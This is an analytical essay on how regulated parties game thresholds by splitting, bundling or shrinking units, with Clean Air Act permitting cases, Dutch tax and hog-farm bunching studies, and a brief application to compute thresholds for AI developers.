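# How the unit of regulation shapes gaming in AI oversight

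## What is a unit of regulation, and how can it be gamed?

Over 18 months in the early 1990s, 3M's research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota, obtained 12 minor air permits. Four of them together let it emit an extra 119.2 tons a year of volatile organic compounds, the solvent vapours that help to form smog. A single project adding 40 tons or more would ordinarily have gone through a much stricter federal review.

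John Rasnic set out these totals for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Applicability of New Source Review Circumvention Guidance to 3M* in June 1993. 3M and Minnesota's pollution agency had counted each project separately because each 3M division kept its own research schedule. Rasnic replied that under the statute the whole Maplewood plant was one facility. Everyone involved already knew about the 40-ton threshold, since EPA (1987), in a letter to 3M about an earlier project at the same plant, had discussed how to write a permit that would keep a new coating machine out of the review.

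A unit of regulation is whatever a rule counts as one thing when determining who comes under it, what they owe and how large a penalty can grow. It may be a factory, a company, a tax return or a day, and in recent AI laws it may be a model or a developer. In *Slices and Lumps*, a book on division and aggregation in law, Lee Anne Fennell (2019) gives the example of a momentary lapse of judgement. A court may reach a different legal conclusion if it looks at the lapse alone than if it looks at the person's whole record of careful or careless behaviour.

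The unit of regulation can determine whether a rule applies, how much is owed and how penalties multiply, and a single statute can use a different unit for each. At Maplewood, the choice between project and plant determined whether the stricter review applied. From 2009, Dutch corporate tax was 20 percent of the first €200,000 on a tax return and 25.5 percent of the rest, so the tax on a given profit depended on how many returns the owners spread it across. The Clean Air Act, in the text that the research centre TRAC reproduces, allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 "per day for each violation". Under that text, a 30-day leak could cost the owner up to $750,000 if it counted as one violation, or up to $2.25 million if it breached three permit conditions and each breach counted separately.

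### Five ways to change the count

A firm can change its count in at least five ways, and real schemes often mix them.

- Splitting divides one activity into several units, so that each falls below a threshold or carries fewer duties. A Dutch company with €400,000 of profit becomes two companies with €200,000 each.
- Bundling combines several activities into one unit, to meet duties once or to offset increases with decreases. A parent company and its subsidiaries file one tax return and set the losses of one against the profits of another.
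- Relabelling moves an activity into a category that the rule does not cover, without dividing or combining it. A shareholder presents a dividend as a corporate reorganisation.
- Shrinking to fit means doing less, so as to stay under the line. A French firm stops hiring at 49 employees because certain labour rules begin at fifty, one of several such distortions in the survey of evidence that opens Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*.
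- Transfer to another owner puts the activity in the hands of somebody below the line. US caps on debit-card fees begin at banks with $10 billion in assets, and Zywicki (2026) describes partnerships between financial-technology firms and banks whose main purpose is to avoid that cliff.

### Avoidance, evasion and real reduction

*Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) is the classic American case on where lawful tax avoidance ends. A taxpayer owned a company that held 1,000 valuable shares, and she would have owed tax on a dividend if the company had given them to her directly. Instead, she set up a new corporation on 18 September 1928, had the shares moved into it three days later, and dissolved it on 24 September. She then took the shares herself, relying on a provision that exempted corporate reorganisations from the dividend tax. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may lawfully reduce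 or avoid their taxes, and that a tax motive does not disqualify a genuine reorganisation. But this corporation had done nothing except receive the shares and pass them on, so the Court disregarded it and she owed the dividend tax.

Lawful avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule applies less, where the arrangement is what it appears to be. Unlawful evasion means escaping a duty that does apply, through concealment or a sham. Some cases fall between the two. The taxpayer in *Gregory* hid nothing, but her device failed, so she owed the tax but was not convicted of a crime.

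The EPA has taken a harder line on air permits, treating a permit as void from the start if its conditions do not match how the owner plans to run the plant. Rasnic treated a series of minor permits that avoids the major review the same way. His memo lists evidence for investigators to look for: several applications within a short time, a loan application that presents the projects as one, production forecasts above the permitted level, remarks by company representatives, and signs that any sensible management would plan the projects together. 3M had a reasonable answer to some of this. It told the agency that its divisions made their own funding decisions and that each project was viable without the others. Rasnic accepted that this might be true but still wanted the agency to look at the plant's expected research activity as a whole, whatever 3M had intended. EPA's *Project Aggregation*,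 an index of guidance last updated in March 2026, still lists the memo, but the listing does not guarantee that it reflects current views.

Merger law has a comparable provision, Rule 801.90, which lets US agencies disregard a device for avoiding the duty to notify them of a merger. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) uses the chip maker NVIDIA's deal with Groq as its example. The law firm argues that the rule should cover such a deal only if it involves subterfuge and lacks economic substance. It also describes enforcement as sporadic, and the arithmetic below depends heavily on the odds of enforcement.

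Legality is a poor guide to harm, however. Suppose a plant makes 60 tons of a product and regulation starts at 25 tons per plant. Each ton does 1 unit of harm without regulation and 0.5 with it, so the regulated plant does 30 units of harm. If the owner splits it into three exempt plants of 20 tons each, the harm rises to 60. If the owner instead cuts production to just under 25 tons, the harm falls to about 25, less than under regulation.

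Kaplow derives the general form. A firm that drops from a regulated output q<sub>R</sub> to an exempt output q<sub>E</sub> changes the harm by

h<sub>N</sub>q<sub>E</sub> − h<sub>R</sub>q<sub>R</sub>

where h<sub>N</sub> and h<sub>R</sub> are the harm per unit of output without and with regulation. The result can have either sign. If regulation cut the harm to 0.3 per ton in the example above, the regulated total would be 18, and shrinking would be the worse outcome. In one version of Kaplow's model no firm ends up under the regulation at all, and its entire benefit comes from firms that shrink to escape it. So it would be a mistake to treat every firm just below a line as a cheat. The gain does disappear if exempt rivals take up the production that the shrinking firm gave up, and Kaplow warns that exemptions draw harmful activity towards small firms in this way. A real reduction is a fall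 in the total harm, across everyone who carries on the activity, whatever the motive.

### When splitting pays

Keep the activity of size x = 60 and the threshold T = 25. Coming under the rule costs the owner F = 5. Each extra unit costs s = 2 to create, a figure that should include the lawyers and also whatever efficiency the owner loses by running things separately. Two units of 30 would still be over the line, so the owner needs n = 3, of 20 each. One unit exists already, and the other two cost 4. Splitting pays when

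(n − 1)s < F

which here means 4 < 5, a saving of 1. The condition also puts a ceiling on size. A fourth unit would raise the cost to 6, so with these numbers an activity of 75 or more stays whole and complies. The temptation is greatest a little way above the threshold, which is one reason why economists look for bunching, an unusual crowd of firms just below it.

Now add a regulator who has a 0.3 chance of recombining the units, and who then charges the owner F plus a penalty of 2. The expected cost of splitting is

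4 + 0.3 × (5 + 2) = 6.1

and the owner does better to pay 5 and comply. The break-even chance is only one in seven, because the owner has already sunk 4 into the split and stood to save just 1. Without any penalty it would be one in five.

Massenz (2025), in *Tax-Motivated Firm Splitting*, measured something close to this in the Netherlands. Splitting a firm could save up to €11,000 a year in tax because the first €200,000 of taxable income was taxed at a lower rate. Setting up each new company cost about €2,049 and, until October 2012, also required at least €18,000 in share capital. Massenz compared firms whose taxable income had peaked between €175,000 and €300,000 before 2009 with firms whose income had peaked between €100,000 and €175,000. The number of companies per owner changed little until 2012, when the capital requirement was abolished. From then until 2018, it was about 0.6 percent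 higher in the higher-income group. Total assets and employment in that group did not measurably change, as one would expect if owners were dividing businesses only on paper.

This effect is small. Massenz considers the estimates a lower bound, because the data cover only owners who both hold a substantial stake and work in the firm. The incentive was also weaker for most of these firms than the headline figure implies. A company with €300,000 of profit would save €5,500 a year, before the cost of any extra bookkeeping. The records begin in 2007, so there is only one earlier year in which to check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. Still, the timing fits the model. Owners had had a reason to split their firms since 2009, and they did so once the price of a new unit fell and the tax break looked permanent.

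Bundling, the opposite of splitting, lowers an owner's costs when each unit carries its own set of duties. If each set costs d, then m units cost md. Merging them into one unit reduces the cost to d and saves (m − 1)d. For example, merging four permits that cost 2 each to maintain saves 6. If the merged unit then crosses a threshold and incurs the coverage cost of 5, the saving shrinks to 1.

Dutch corporate groups that filed jointly could offset losses immediately and deal with the tax authority through one return, but the whole group got only one €200,000 band at the lower rate. About 56 percent of the more exposed firms filed jointly before the reform. Massenz found that this share fell afterwards by 1.8 percentage points relative to the comparison firms. The drop was visible by 2010, two years before the rise in new companies. Leaving a joint return took little more than a request to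 the tax authority.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a trained neural network, a large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is one or more models plus the software, tools and safeguards that make them usable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT running on GPT-4o as an example of a system. The paper defines a developer as the entity that undertakes to create a model. It lets one developer include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners cannot escape a threshold by dividing the work between companies.

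A training run is one continuous process of computation that produces or alters a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It does not depend on how fast the chips are. The EU uses training compute as an indicator of which models count as general-purpose. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that it does so because the Commission thought it unfeasible to draw up a precise list of capabilities. An annex to the guidelines (European Commission, 2025) covers how to estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's architecture.

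A language model's developer usually starts with pre-training, a long run in which the model learns to predict text. Other kinds of training can follow. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student and teacher can belong to different companies. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) has an entry for "adversarial distillation attack", an attempt to copy a model's knowledge or behaviour by querying it repeatedly.

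Inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers, can increase what a model can do without adding to its training compute. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), credits some of the past year's progress to "inference-time scaling", or letting a model use more computing power while it works on its output. Two systems with identical training compute can therefore differ a good deal in ability.

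Suppose a company pre-trains a base model, fine-tunes one copy for medicine, trains a second copy on programming problems with reinforcement learning, distils a small, cheap version, and offers the last three in a single chat application. The company is then one developer with one system, four models and at least four training runs. Perhaps only the first run comes near a compute threshold. Creating an extra unit may also cost almost nothing, since a company can save a half-trained model, stop, and resume training from the saved copy. AI statutes differ on whether this counts as one run or two. Where it counts as two, s is close to zero, and with the same F and penalty as before, the regulator would have to recombine the units more than five times in seven to make splitting unprofitable.

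## When do several pollution sources count as one facility?

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit before it builds or expands a plant that pollutes the air, and the permit's requirements depend on whether the plant is a major source. A plant is a major source if its potential to emit, the most it could release under its design and enforceable limits, exceeds a set tonnage. An owner can therefore lower a plant's potential to emit by accepting an enforceable cap or installing smaller equipment. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) gives the thresholds for a new plant in an area with acceptable air as 100 tons a year of a pollutant in 28 listed industries and 250 tons in all others. In a nonattainment area, where the air fails a national standard, the threshold is 100 tons or lower.

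New Source Review is the permit programme for new and expanded plants. In an area with acceptable air, the owner of a major source has to install the best available control technology, model the effect on local air, analyse wider impacts and go through a public process. In a nonattainment area, the owner has to meet the lowest achievable emission rate, buy offsets (cuts that somebody else has made) and show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. Minor sources may need a state permit, but federal rules prescribe much less about it and states vary widely. Major sources also face delays, and EPA's May 2026 proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, would let owners build parts that emit nothing while they wait for a permit.

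A major source also needs an operating permit, which lists all of the plant's air pollution obligations in one document. The EPA has 45 days to object to the permit, and if it does not, anyone may petition it to do so.

GAF, which makes roofing shingles in West Dallas, left the major category in 2022. *'Major' Problem in Texas*, a late-2023 Inside Climate News investigation of ten disputed permits, reported that GAF's permit had allowed up to 129 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. When the company sought a routine renewal in 2021, dozens of neighbours spent hours testifying against it. The state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), approved the renewal anyway, and the EPA responded with 16 pages of objections. GAF then asked TCEQ to void the major permit, rather than revising its application, and applied for a minor one at roughly 80 tons, which required neither public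 input nor federal review.

To get down to that figure, GAF offered to retire one of its two production lines and to cut other sulphur emissions. TCEQ's own review noted that the line had been idle since 2017, so retiring it took nothing out of the air. GAF says it reduced its emissions voluntarily because of the neighbours' concerns, while Wendi Hammond, a legal-aid lawyer, called the application "just a paper exercise". Both figures are ceilings, and the real reduction depends on what the working line had been emitting. (For hazardous pollutants, which do not include sulphur dioxide, a policy called "once in, always in" used to block such an exit.)

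### The three-part test for a single source

A plant's boundaries have to be settled before its emissions can be compared with a threshold. Under rules that date from 1980, the EPA treats polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. An owner who wants two sources only has to make sure that one of these conditions isn't met. If the threshold for a major source is 100 tons, two units that emit 60 tons each then count as two minor sources instead of one major source that emits 120 tons.

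Regulators can usually determine a source's industrial grouping by looking up its code in the government's Standard Industrial Classification, which puts chemicals in major group 28, for example, and oil and gas extraction in group 13. Disputes arise over support facilities, because the EPA has usually grouped an operation that mainly serves another with the one it serves. The EPA's *Single Source Determination*, an index of past rulings, has entries on a Colorado brewery and a nearby landfarm, and on an Oscar Mayer food plant and six electric generating units.

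Adjacency has caused more trouble. For decades the EPA considered how closely two sites worked together as well as how far apart they were, and in 1997 one of its regional offices treated a minerals plant and a pump station more than 20 miles away as one facility. The practice ran into difficulty in Michigan, where Summit Petroleum owned a plant that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas and about 100 wells that supplied it from across 43 square miles. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant alone had the potential to emit just under 100 tons a year, so counting even one or two wells as part of it made it a major source.

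In October 2010 the EPA ruled that the wells, the flares and the plant were one source because they depended on each other. A federal appeals court rejected this by two votes to one in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. EPA* (2012). The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, and that why two sites are connected does not affect how near they are. The dissenting judge thought the word was ambiguous enough to let the agency decide what it meant.

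Both readings have merit. A functional test catches an owner who spaces out the parts of a single plant, which a distance test would miss. But a functional test could also join sites at opposite ends of a long pipeline, and the EPA wrote in 1980 that it did not mean to combine activities many miles apart along such a line. Owners also found the test's results hard to predict. After losing in court, the EPA told its regional offices to keep using the functional test outside the four states that the court covered. Another appeals court struck down that instruction in 2014.

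For onshore oil and gas, the EPA then set a specific distance. Since 2016, equipment has counted as adjacent if it is on the same surface site, or on sites within a quarter of a mile of each other that share equipment. Two well pads that feed the same tanks are therefore adjacent if they are 400 yards apart, but not if they are 500 yards apart. This gave drillers certainty, but also let them plan their spacing to keep sites separate. In November 2019 the EPA interpreted "adjacent" to mean physical proximity alone for every other industry, but it set no distance.

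The EPA also narrowed its definition of common control. It used to consider whether one company could influence another or depended on it, and in 1995 a regional office presumed common control when a new company set up on the land of an existing major source. In an April 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and Meadowbrook Energy, which processes landfill gas, the EPA limited control to the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air rules apply to the other business or whether it complies with them. A company that gets all its gas from one landfill depends on that landfill but can still run its own pollution controls. The change soon reopened old cases, such as that of a New Jersey landfill and generator that appear in the EPA index in 2009 and again in 2019.

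This makes sense as a matter of responsibility, since a company should not have to answer for breaches it cannot prevent. But an owner can now keep a second set of emissions out of its own total by having an independent company build and run the equipment. The same issue arises with gas turbines beside data centres.

States issue most permits and apply the test themselves. At Ingleside, on Corpus Christi Bay, the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge asked TCEQ to treat the oil and gas operations of one energy centre as separate sites. TCEQ refused three times between July 2021 and January 2022. According to Inside Climate News, the consultant on the application then sent TCEQ a three-page memo from a Houston law firm, copying in an oil lobbyist who had once run the agency, and TCEQ agreed to the split. Enbridge says it is following federal and state rules. The sequence looks bad, but TCEQ may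 have changed its mind because the law firm had the better argument.

Freeport LNG, a gas export company south of Houston, similarly got its liquefaction plant counted separately from the plant that pretreats the gas. TCEQ gave the liquefaction plant a minor permit in 2018 for 6 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The plant reported nearly 119 tons of unexpected emissions in 2019 and 103 tons in 2020, in an area where the threshold for a major source was 25 tons a year.

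### The project as a second unit

A plant that is already major goes through the full review only for a major modification. Here the unit is the project, meaning a physical change or a change in how the plant operates. The EPA uses a two-step calculation. The first step is to check whether the project by itself raises emissions by a significant amount, which is 40 tons a year for volatile organic compounds, nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide. If it does, the second step is to add the plant's other creditable increases and decreases over a five-year period and check whether the net increase is still significant. The owner needs a major permit only if the increase is significant at both steps.

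Suppose an owner plans equipment that will emit 60 tons. If the owner files it as one project and nothing else at the plant changes, both steps give 60 tons and the full review applies. If the owner files it as two projects of 30 tons each, neither reaches 40 tons at step 1. The calculation then stops before step 2, which would have added the two together, even though the plant still emits 60 tons more.

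In its 2018 notice the EPA worried that firms could "carve up" a project like this. Its remedy is project aggregation, which counts nominally separate projects as one when treating them separately would be unreasonable. In 2006 the agency tried to write a rule on when to do so. It found no clear dividing line and in January 2009 published an interpretation instead, under which changes form one project if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. Signs of this include joint planning, a common engineering study, linked equipment, and a change that would lose much of its benefit without the other. Two production lines that make different products and share no equipment would usually be separate projects. After the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked for reconsideration, the EPA suspended the interpretation and in 2010 proposed to revoke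 it, but in 2018 decided to keep it.

3M would have found this test easier to pass than the one it faced at Maplewood. Rasnic had reasoned that the plant's research projects all served its "overall basic purpose" and that nobody could presume they were independent. The EPA now considers that phrase likely to lead to mistakes, since almost any investment at a plant supports the company's aim of making a profit. 3M's point that its divisions planned and funded their work separately would carry more weight today, although shared equipment could still link some of the projects.

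The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate projects, but it does not presume that simultaneous changes belong together. It measures the gap between the approvals of the minor permits or, where there is no permit, between construction start dates. The EPA reasoned that three years is long enough to make independence likely and short enough to fit the way industry plans construction. Evidence of a phased investment plan can overcome the presumption. In the earlier splitting model, the burden of creating an extra unit is then a three-year delay to part of the project. States may keep their own interpretation of a project, though the EPA encourages them to adopt this one.

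Which emissions are counted in a project matters as much as how many projects there are. In 2018 Flint Hills, a subsidiary of Koch Industries, applied to expand its Ingleside oil terminal, listing 39.7 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, with 37.4 from routine operation and 2.3 from maintenance. Three years later, Inside Climate News reported, the company asked to raise the routine figure to 38.1 tons and left out the maintenance emissions, saying the amendment did not increase them. With the 2.3 tons added back, the total is 40.4. Colin Cox, a lawyer then with the Environmental Integrity Project, sued over the omission in November 2022.

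### Netting, the bubble and project accounting

Suppose the owner who adds 60 tons also closes an old unit that emitted 30. The net increase is 30 tons, which is below the 40-ton threshold, so the owner avoids the review. Subtracting the decrease from the increase is called netting, and it is a form of bundling. Unlike the owner who split the project, this one has removed some pollution.

Netting depends on treating the whole plant as one unit. The regulator imagines a bubble over the site and counts only what comes out of the top. In 1981 the EPA allowed states to use this plantwide definition in nonattainment areas. NRDC challenged it and won in a lower court, which held that a bubble did not suit a programme meant to improve the air. The Supreme Court reversed in *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), finding that Congress had not settled the question and that the EPA's definition was a reasonable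 way to reconcile cleaner air with economic growth. In 2024 the Court abandoned *Chevron*'s general rule of deference to agencies but said the holding on the Clean Air Act still stood.

The argument for the bubble, which treats a whole plant as one source, is that it lets an owner cut pollution where doing so costs least. Suppose an owner must cut 30 tons of emissions, and each ton costs $10,000 to cut at the new unit but $2,000 at an old boiler. Cutting at the boiler costs $60,000 instead of $300,000, and the plant's total emissions fall by the same amount. An owner who can offset new emissions this way also has a reason to replace old equipment sooner, instead of keeping it running to avoid a permit.

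However, a plant in a polluted area can keep replacing old units with new ones, hold its total emissions steady, and never install the best controls on any of them. Some of the decreases would have happened anyway. If the old unit was about to close for good, emissions would have fallen by 30 tons without the project. With the project they rise by 30 tons, so it adds 60 tons compared with what would have happened otherwise.

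Before 2018 the EPA generally credited decreases only at step 2. It changed this by memorandum in March 2018 and by rule in November 2020, according to its court brief defending the rule (EPA 2026). This change, called project emissions accounting, lets the owner count both a project's increases and its decreases at step 1. It affects the result once earlier projects have changed the plant's emissions, as in the last column below, where an unrelated project added 15 tons two years earlier.

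| How the owner files | Step 1 | Review with no earlier change? | Review with 15 tons added earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project of 60 tons | 60 | Yes (net 60) | Yes (net 75) |
| Two projects of 30 tons | 30 and 30 | No | No |
| 60 added and 30 closed, decreases only at step 2 | 60 | No (net 30) | Yes (net 45) |
| 60 added and 30 closed, decreases at step 1 | 30 | No | No |

Counting decreases as well as increases at step 1 is easy to defend when a company replaces a boiler that emits 100 tons with one that emits 60. If only increases count, the swap registers as a 60-ton rise and the owner must reconstruct five years of changes, even though emissions fall. The case is weaker when the decrease has little to do with the increase. The EPA recognised in its 2018 notice that a firm might escape review through a "wholly artificial grouping" of activities, the reverse of splitting a project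 up. JD Supra's *The PEA Rule at a Crossroads* summarises environmental groups' argument that the rule distorts the statutory trigger and could let plants bypass pollution controls.

A promised decrease also has to happen. If the owner in the example never closes the old unit, the plant emits 60 tons more without a review, as if the owner had split the project. In May 2024 the EPA issued a proposal that included more record-keeping, a possible requirement that decreases counted at step 1 be enforceable, and a possible new definition of "project". It withdrew the proposal in July 2025, explaining that the changes lacked sufficient justification and could unnecessarily burden companies and permitting agencies (EPA, 2025).

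At the May 2026 argument in the challenge to the 2020 rule, Judge Brad Garcia pressed the parties on how closely a decrease must relate to the new development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026). The appeals court upheld the rule on 28 July, unanimously according to the manufacturers' association NAM, which had joined the case on the EPA's side. The law firm Liskow, in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s NSR “Project Emissions Accounting” Rule* (2026), expects objectors to challenge particular uses of the rule instead, and artificial groupings are an obvious target.

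### The Houston terminal

Intercontinental Terminals Company (ITC) stores chemicals and petroleum products for other firms on a 180-acre site in Pasadena, Texas, less than ten miles from downtown Houston. In 2011 it applied to build docks, a railyard, a truck terminal and 22 tanks there. Houston was then in "severe" nonattainment for ozone, so the threshold for a major source of volatile organic compounds was 25 tons a year. ITC asked for a limit of 24.9 tons. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) granted the permit in 2012. Its engineer Kurt Kind wrote in his review that "the site will ultimately be major", although the initial construction would stay minor.

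Two years later ITC applied to add 19 more tanks, with another 24.9 tons, as an independent minor source. Together the two groups came to 49.8 tons, almost double the threshold. Jesse Lovegren, who reviewed the application for TCEQ, wrote a nine-page memo in July 2014 explaining why he found it hard to see the two groups as separate projects, and told colleagues that he was concerned about "NSR circumvention" (NSR is New Source Review). ITC's consultants answered his follow-up questions, but the answers did not satisfy him. Inside Climate News, which obtained the file, quotes remarks that TCEQ staff prepared for a meeting that October: "It is not our place to guide applicants through loopholes". Shanon DiSorbo, the head of the consulting firm, told the staff at the meeting that they were "destroying ITC".

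TCEQ then changed course. ITC reduced the scope of its first permit, withdrew the new application and refiled the second group as an amendment to the first permit. Lovegren wrote in January 2015 that the company had done this to remedy the concerns about circumvention "but still avoid undergoing nonattainment review". TCEQ would not explain to the reporters how the refiling, which appears to have changed the paperwork more than the terminal, met its objections.

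Nine months later ITC applied for a third group of 40 more tanks, at first with emissions of 79 tons, which would have made it a major expansion. But TCEQ had recently asked the EPA to ease Houston's classification because the air was improving, and in November 2016 the EPA moved the region from severe to moderate. This raised the threshold for a major source from 25 tons to 100, so the existing terminal, at 49.8 tons, became a minor source again. A minor source needs the full review for an expansion only if the expansion would be major by itself. The third group, which TCEQ approved in July 2017, did not need the full review because its emissions, which eventually came to 97.2 tons, stayed below the threshold.

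The three authorisations add up to 147 tons. The regional threshold was 25 tons when ITC began and 100 when it finished. TCEQ's formal conclusion, in Lovegren's words, was that there was "no indication that ITC has improperly avoided major NSR review". The figures for the third group, taken alone, support that conclusion, and ITC did not set the threshold. The second group is much harder to justify, because the 2012 review had already recorded a plan for a large terminal. Lovegren left TCEQ the following year to work for DiSorbo. In 2022 Houston's air worsened, the EPA put the region back in the severe category and the threshold returned to 25 tons, but ITC's permits did not change.

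The EPA treats minor permits that do not match the owner's real plans as void. Such permits have been called "sham permits" since the agency's 1990 permitting manual. A permit may also be a sham if it covers a set of modules that keeps the source minor and the owner soon applies for more modules that make the total major. In September 2023 the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and two other groups petitioned the EPA to object to ITC's operating permit, partly on this ground. They argued that the three sets of tanks shared much of their equipment and that none would have been viable alone.

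In February 2024 the EPA rejected that claim on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the permits were shams (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part a Petition for Objection*, 2024). TCEQ had announced each construction permit, and the public could have commented or gone to court at the time, so the EPA would not reopen those decisions when reviewing an operating permit. The petitioners replied that no single proceeding had given them a clear chance to challenge the division into three. The EPA disagreed because anyone could have raised the point in 2015 or 2017, and TCEQ received no public comments in either year. It added that its denial "does not mean that the EPA agrees with TCEQ's decisions". The order also describes ITC's terminal as a major source of volatile organic compounds, yet the terminal has never gone through major-source review.

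The petitioners did win one point. ITC estimates its emissions from loading ships with an equation that has a probable error of plus or minus 30 percent, and two of its caps are 24.9 tons, a tenth of a ton below the old threshold. If all 24.9 tons came from loading, actual emissions could be about 32 tons. The EPA ordered TCEQ to account for the error, because otherwise a plant could comply on paper while emitting well over the threshold.

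The petition also covered a smaller addition in 2021, which the petitioners put at 4.35 tons and TCEQ had authorised without public notice. TCEQ later made ITC consider whether to combine it with the earlier projects. ITC counted it with the third group and concluded that the total still did not trigger a review, and the EPA held that this later process had made the complaint moot. An earlier version of the permit capped the third group at 97.71 tons, which comes to 102.06 with the addition. The June 2023 version lowered the cap to 94.75, which would make the sum 99.1, though the EPA did not draw that connection.

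Under the EPA's approach, neighbours who suspect that a facility has been split to avoid stricter rules have to object while the state is considering the permit for each part, or else bring an enforcement case. Public notice of minor permits therefore matters a good deal. The EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), proposed in July 2026, would revise the federal requirements for that notice.

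## How many firms stay just below environmental thresholds?

Reporters and lawyers found ITC's caps of 24.9 tons and Flint Hills' figure of 39.7 tons because they went looking for them, so these examples give little idea of how common such figures are. To measure that, economists sort all the plants or farms in their records by size and check whether more than expected fall just below the threshold.

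### How a bunching study works

In most industries the number of plants changes gradually with size, so there is no reason to expect a jump at 100 tons unless a rule applies there. When one does, some owners keep plants slightly under the line that would otherwise have been slightly over it. This produces a pile-up just below the line and a gap just above it, as in this invented example.

| Potential emissions (tons a year) | Plants expected without the rule | Plants observed |
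|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 to 100 | 55 | 95 |
| 100 to 110 | 50 | 25 |
| 110 to 120 | 45 | 30 |
| 120 to 130 | 40 | 40 |

There are 40 more plants than expected just below the 100-ton threshold and 40 fewer than expected just above it. The avoidance rate depends on the comparison group. Forty is 42 percent of the 95 plants expected between 100 and 120 tons, but only 10 percent of all plants expected above the threshold if that total is 400.

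The middle column is the weak point because nobody can observe its values. Researchers usually estimate them by fitting a smooth curve to the plants well away from the threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers know which amounts set off a bank's alerts, lists two assumptions behind this method. First, manipulation is one-sided and bounded, which here means that owners move only from above the threshold to below it, and only from within a limited range. Second, the distribution would be smooth across the threshold if nobody manipulated anything.

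US hog farms strain both assumptions. Under the Clean Water Act, farms that fatten pigs for market face stricter rules once they hold 2,500 animals of at least 55 pounds. That number did not change in 2003, but the rules above it did. Before then, a farm could do without a permit by stating that it would discharge manure only in a major storm. From 2003 the EPA required every farm above the line to apply for a permit, and to spread manure only at rates that suited its soil and crops. (The EPA dropped the universal duty to apply in 2008, after lawsuits.)

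Suppose a farm earns $10 a year per hog, and rules that apply from 2,500 hogs cost it $5,000 a year. A farm with 2,499 hogs earns $24,990, while one with 2,700 earns only $22,000. The larger farm would need about 3,000 hogs to match the smaller one's earnings. Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, call such a range an "unprofitable zone" and point out that owners can leave it in either direction, so one who would otherwise have chosen 2,900 hogs may expand instead of shrinking. The shortage of farms just above the threshold therefore overstates how many went below it, and the excess of farms just below is a safer guide.

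The smoothness assumption fails because of a building. A standard modern hog barn holds 1,200 animals, so a farm with two full barns has 2,400 hogs whether or not its owner has heard of the rule. Sneeringer and Key counted farms in steps of 100 hogs, using the farm censuses of 1997, 2002 and 2007, and left multiples of 500 and of 1,200 out of the fitted curve. They then took the excess e at 2,400 to 2,499 hogs and subtracted the average excess at one barn and at three:

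A = e<sub>2400</sub> − ½(e<sub>1200</sub> + e<sub>3600</sub>)

This controls for a general preference for full barns, but not for a specific preference for two barns. The timing helps address that second possibility, because the share of farms at 2,400 hogs rose after the 2003 rules, while the shares at 1,200 and 3,600 did not.

The method also needs many firms. Sneeringer and Key reported separate results only for states with at least 100 such farms in every census, a condition that would be hard to meet in an industry with few firms, such as frontier AI.

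### How many farms and plants stay below

The barn adjustment lowers the estimate of how many hog farms stayed just below the line in 2007 from about 7.6 percent of the farms that the rules would have covered to 4.6 percent, or about 153 farms. These figures come from a conference draft that Sneeringer and Key marked as preliminary. Their published article put avoidance at 7.7 percent of the farms that would otherwise have held 2,500 to 5,000 hogs, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). That percentage is not directly comparable with those in the draft, which compared avoiders with farms of every size above the line.

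The rate was around 20 percent in Ohio and Missouri and under 3 percent in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States interpret and enforce the federal rules themselves, and several began tightening their own rules in the late 1990s, so it is unclear which rules the farmers were avoiding. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, describe the distribution of farm sizes as smooth in 2002 and sharply broken by 2007. But in their draft, farms with 2,400 hogs were already more common than expected in 2002, so I would not attribute the whole 2007 excess to the federal change.

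The evidence for air pollution comes from a set of slides, *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025). They collected permit records for 46,348 facilities in nine states, and about half of the data came from Illinois. They found substantial bunching in facilities' potential to emit below the major-source threshold, which is 100 tons a year for about four-fifths of the records.

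They then fitted a model in which major sources pay a fixed cost and a higher price per ton. In the model, no owner deliberately chooses potential emissions between 100 and an estimated 123.6 tons (standard error 1.6), because a plant in that range would do better by getting under 100. Real plants do fall in that range, and the model treats them as the result of random error.

Major sources face closer scrutiny as well as stricter permits. An index that combines inspections, certifications, violations and penalties is about half a standard deviation higher for them. Regulators may find fewer problems at smaller plants because they check less, so recorded violations are a poor guide to how well those plants comply.

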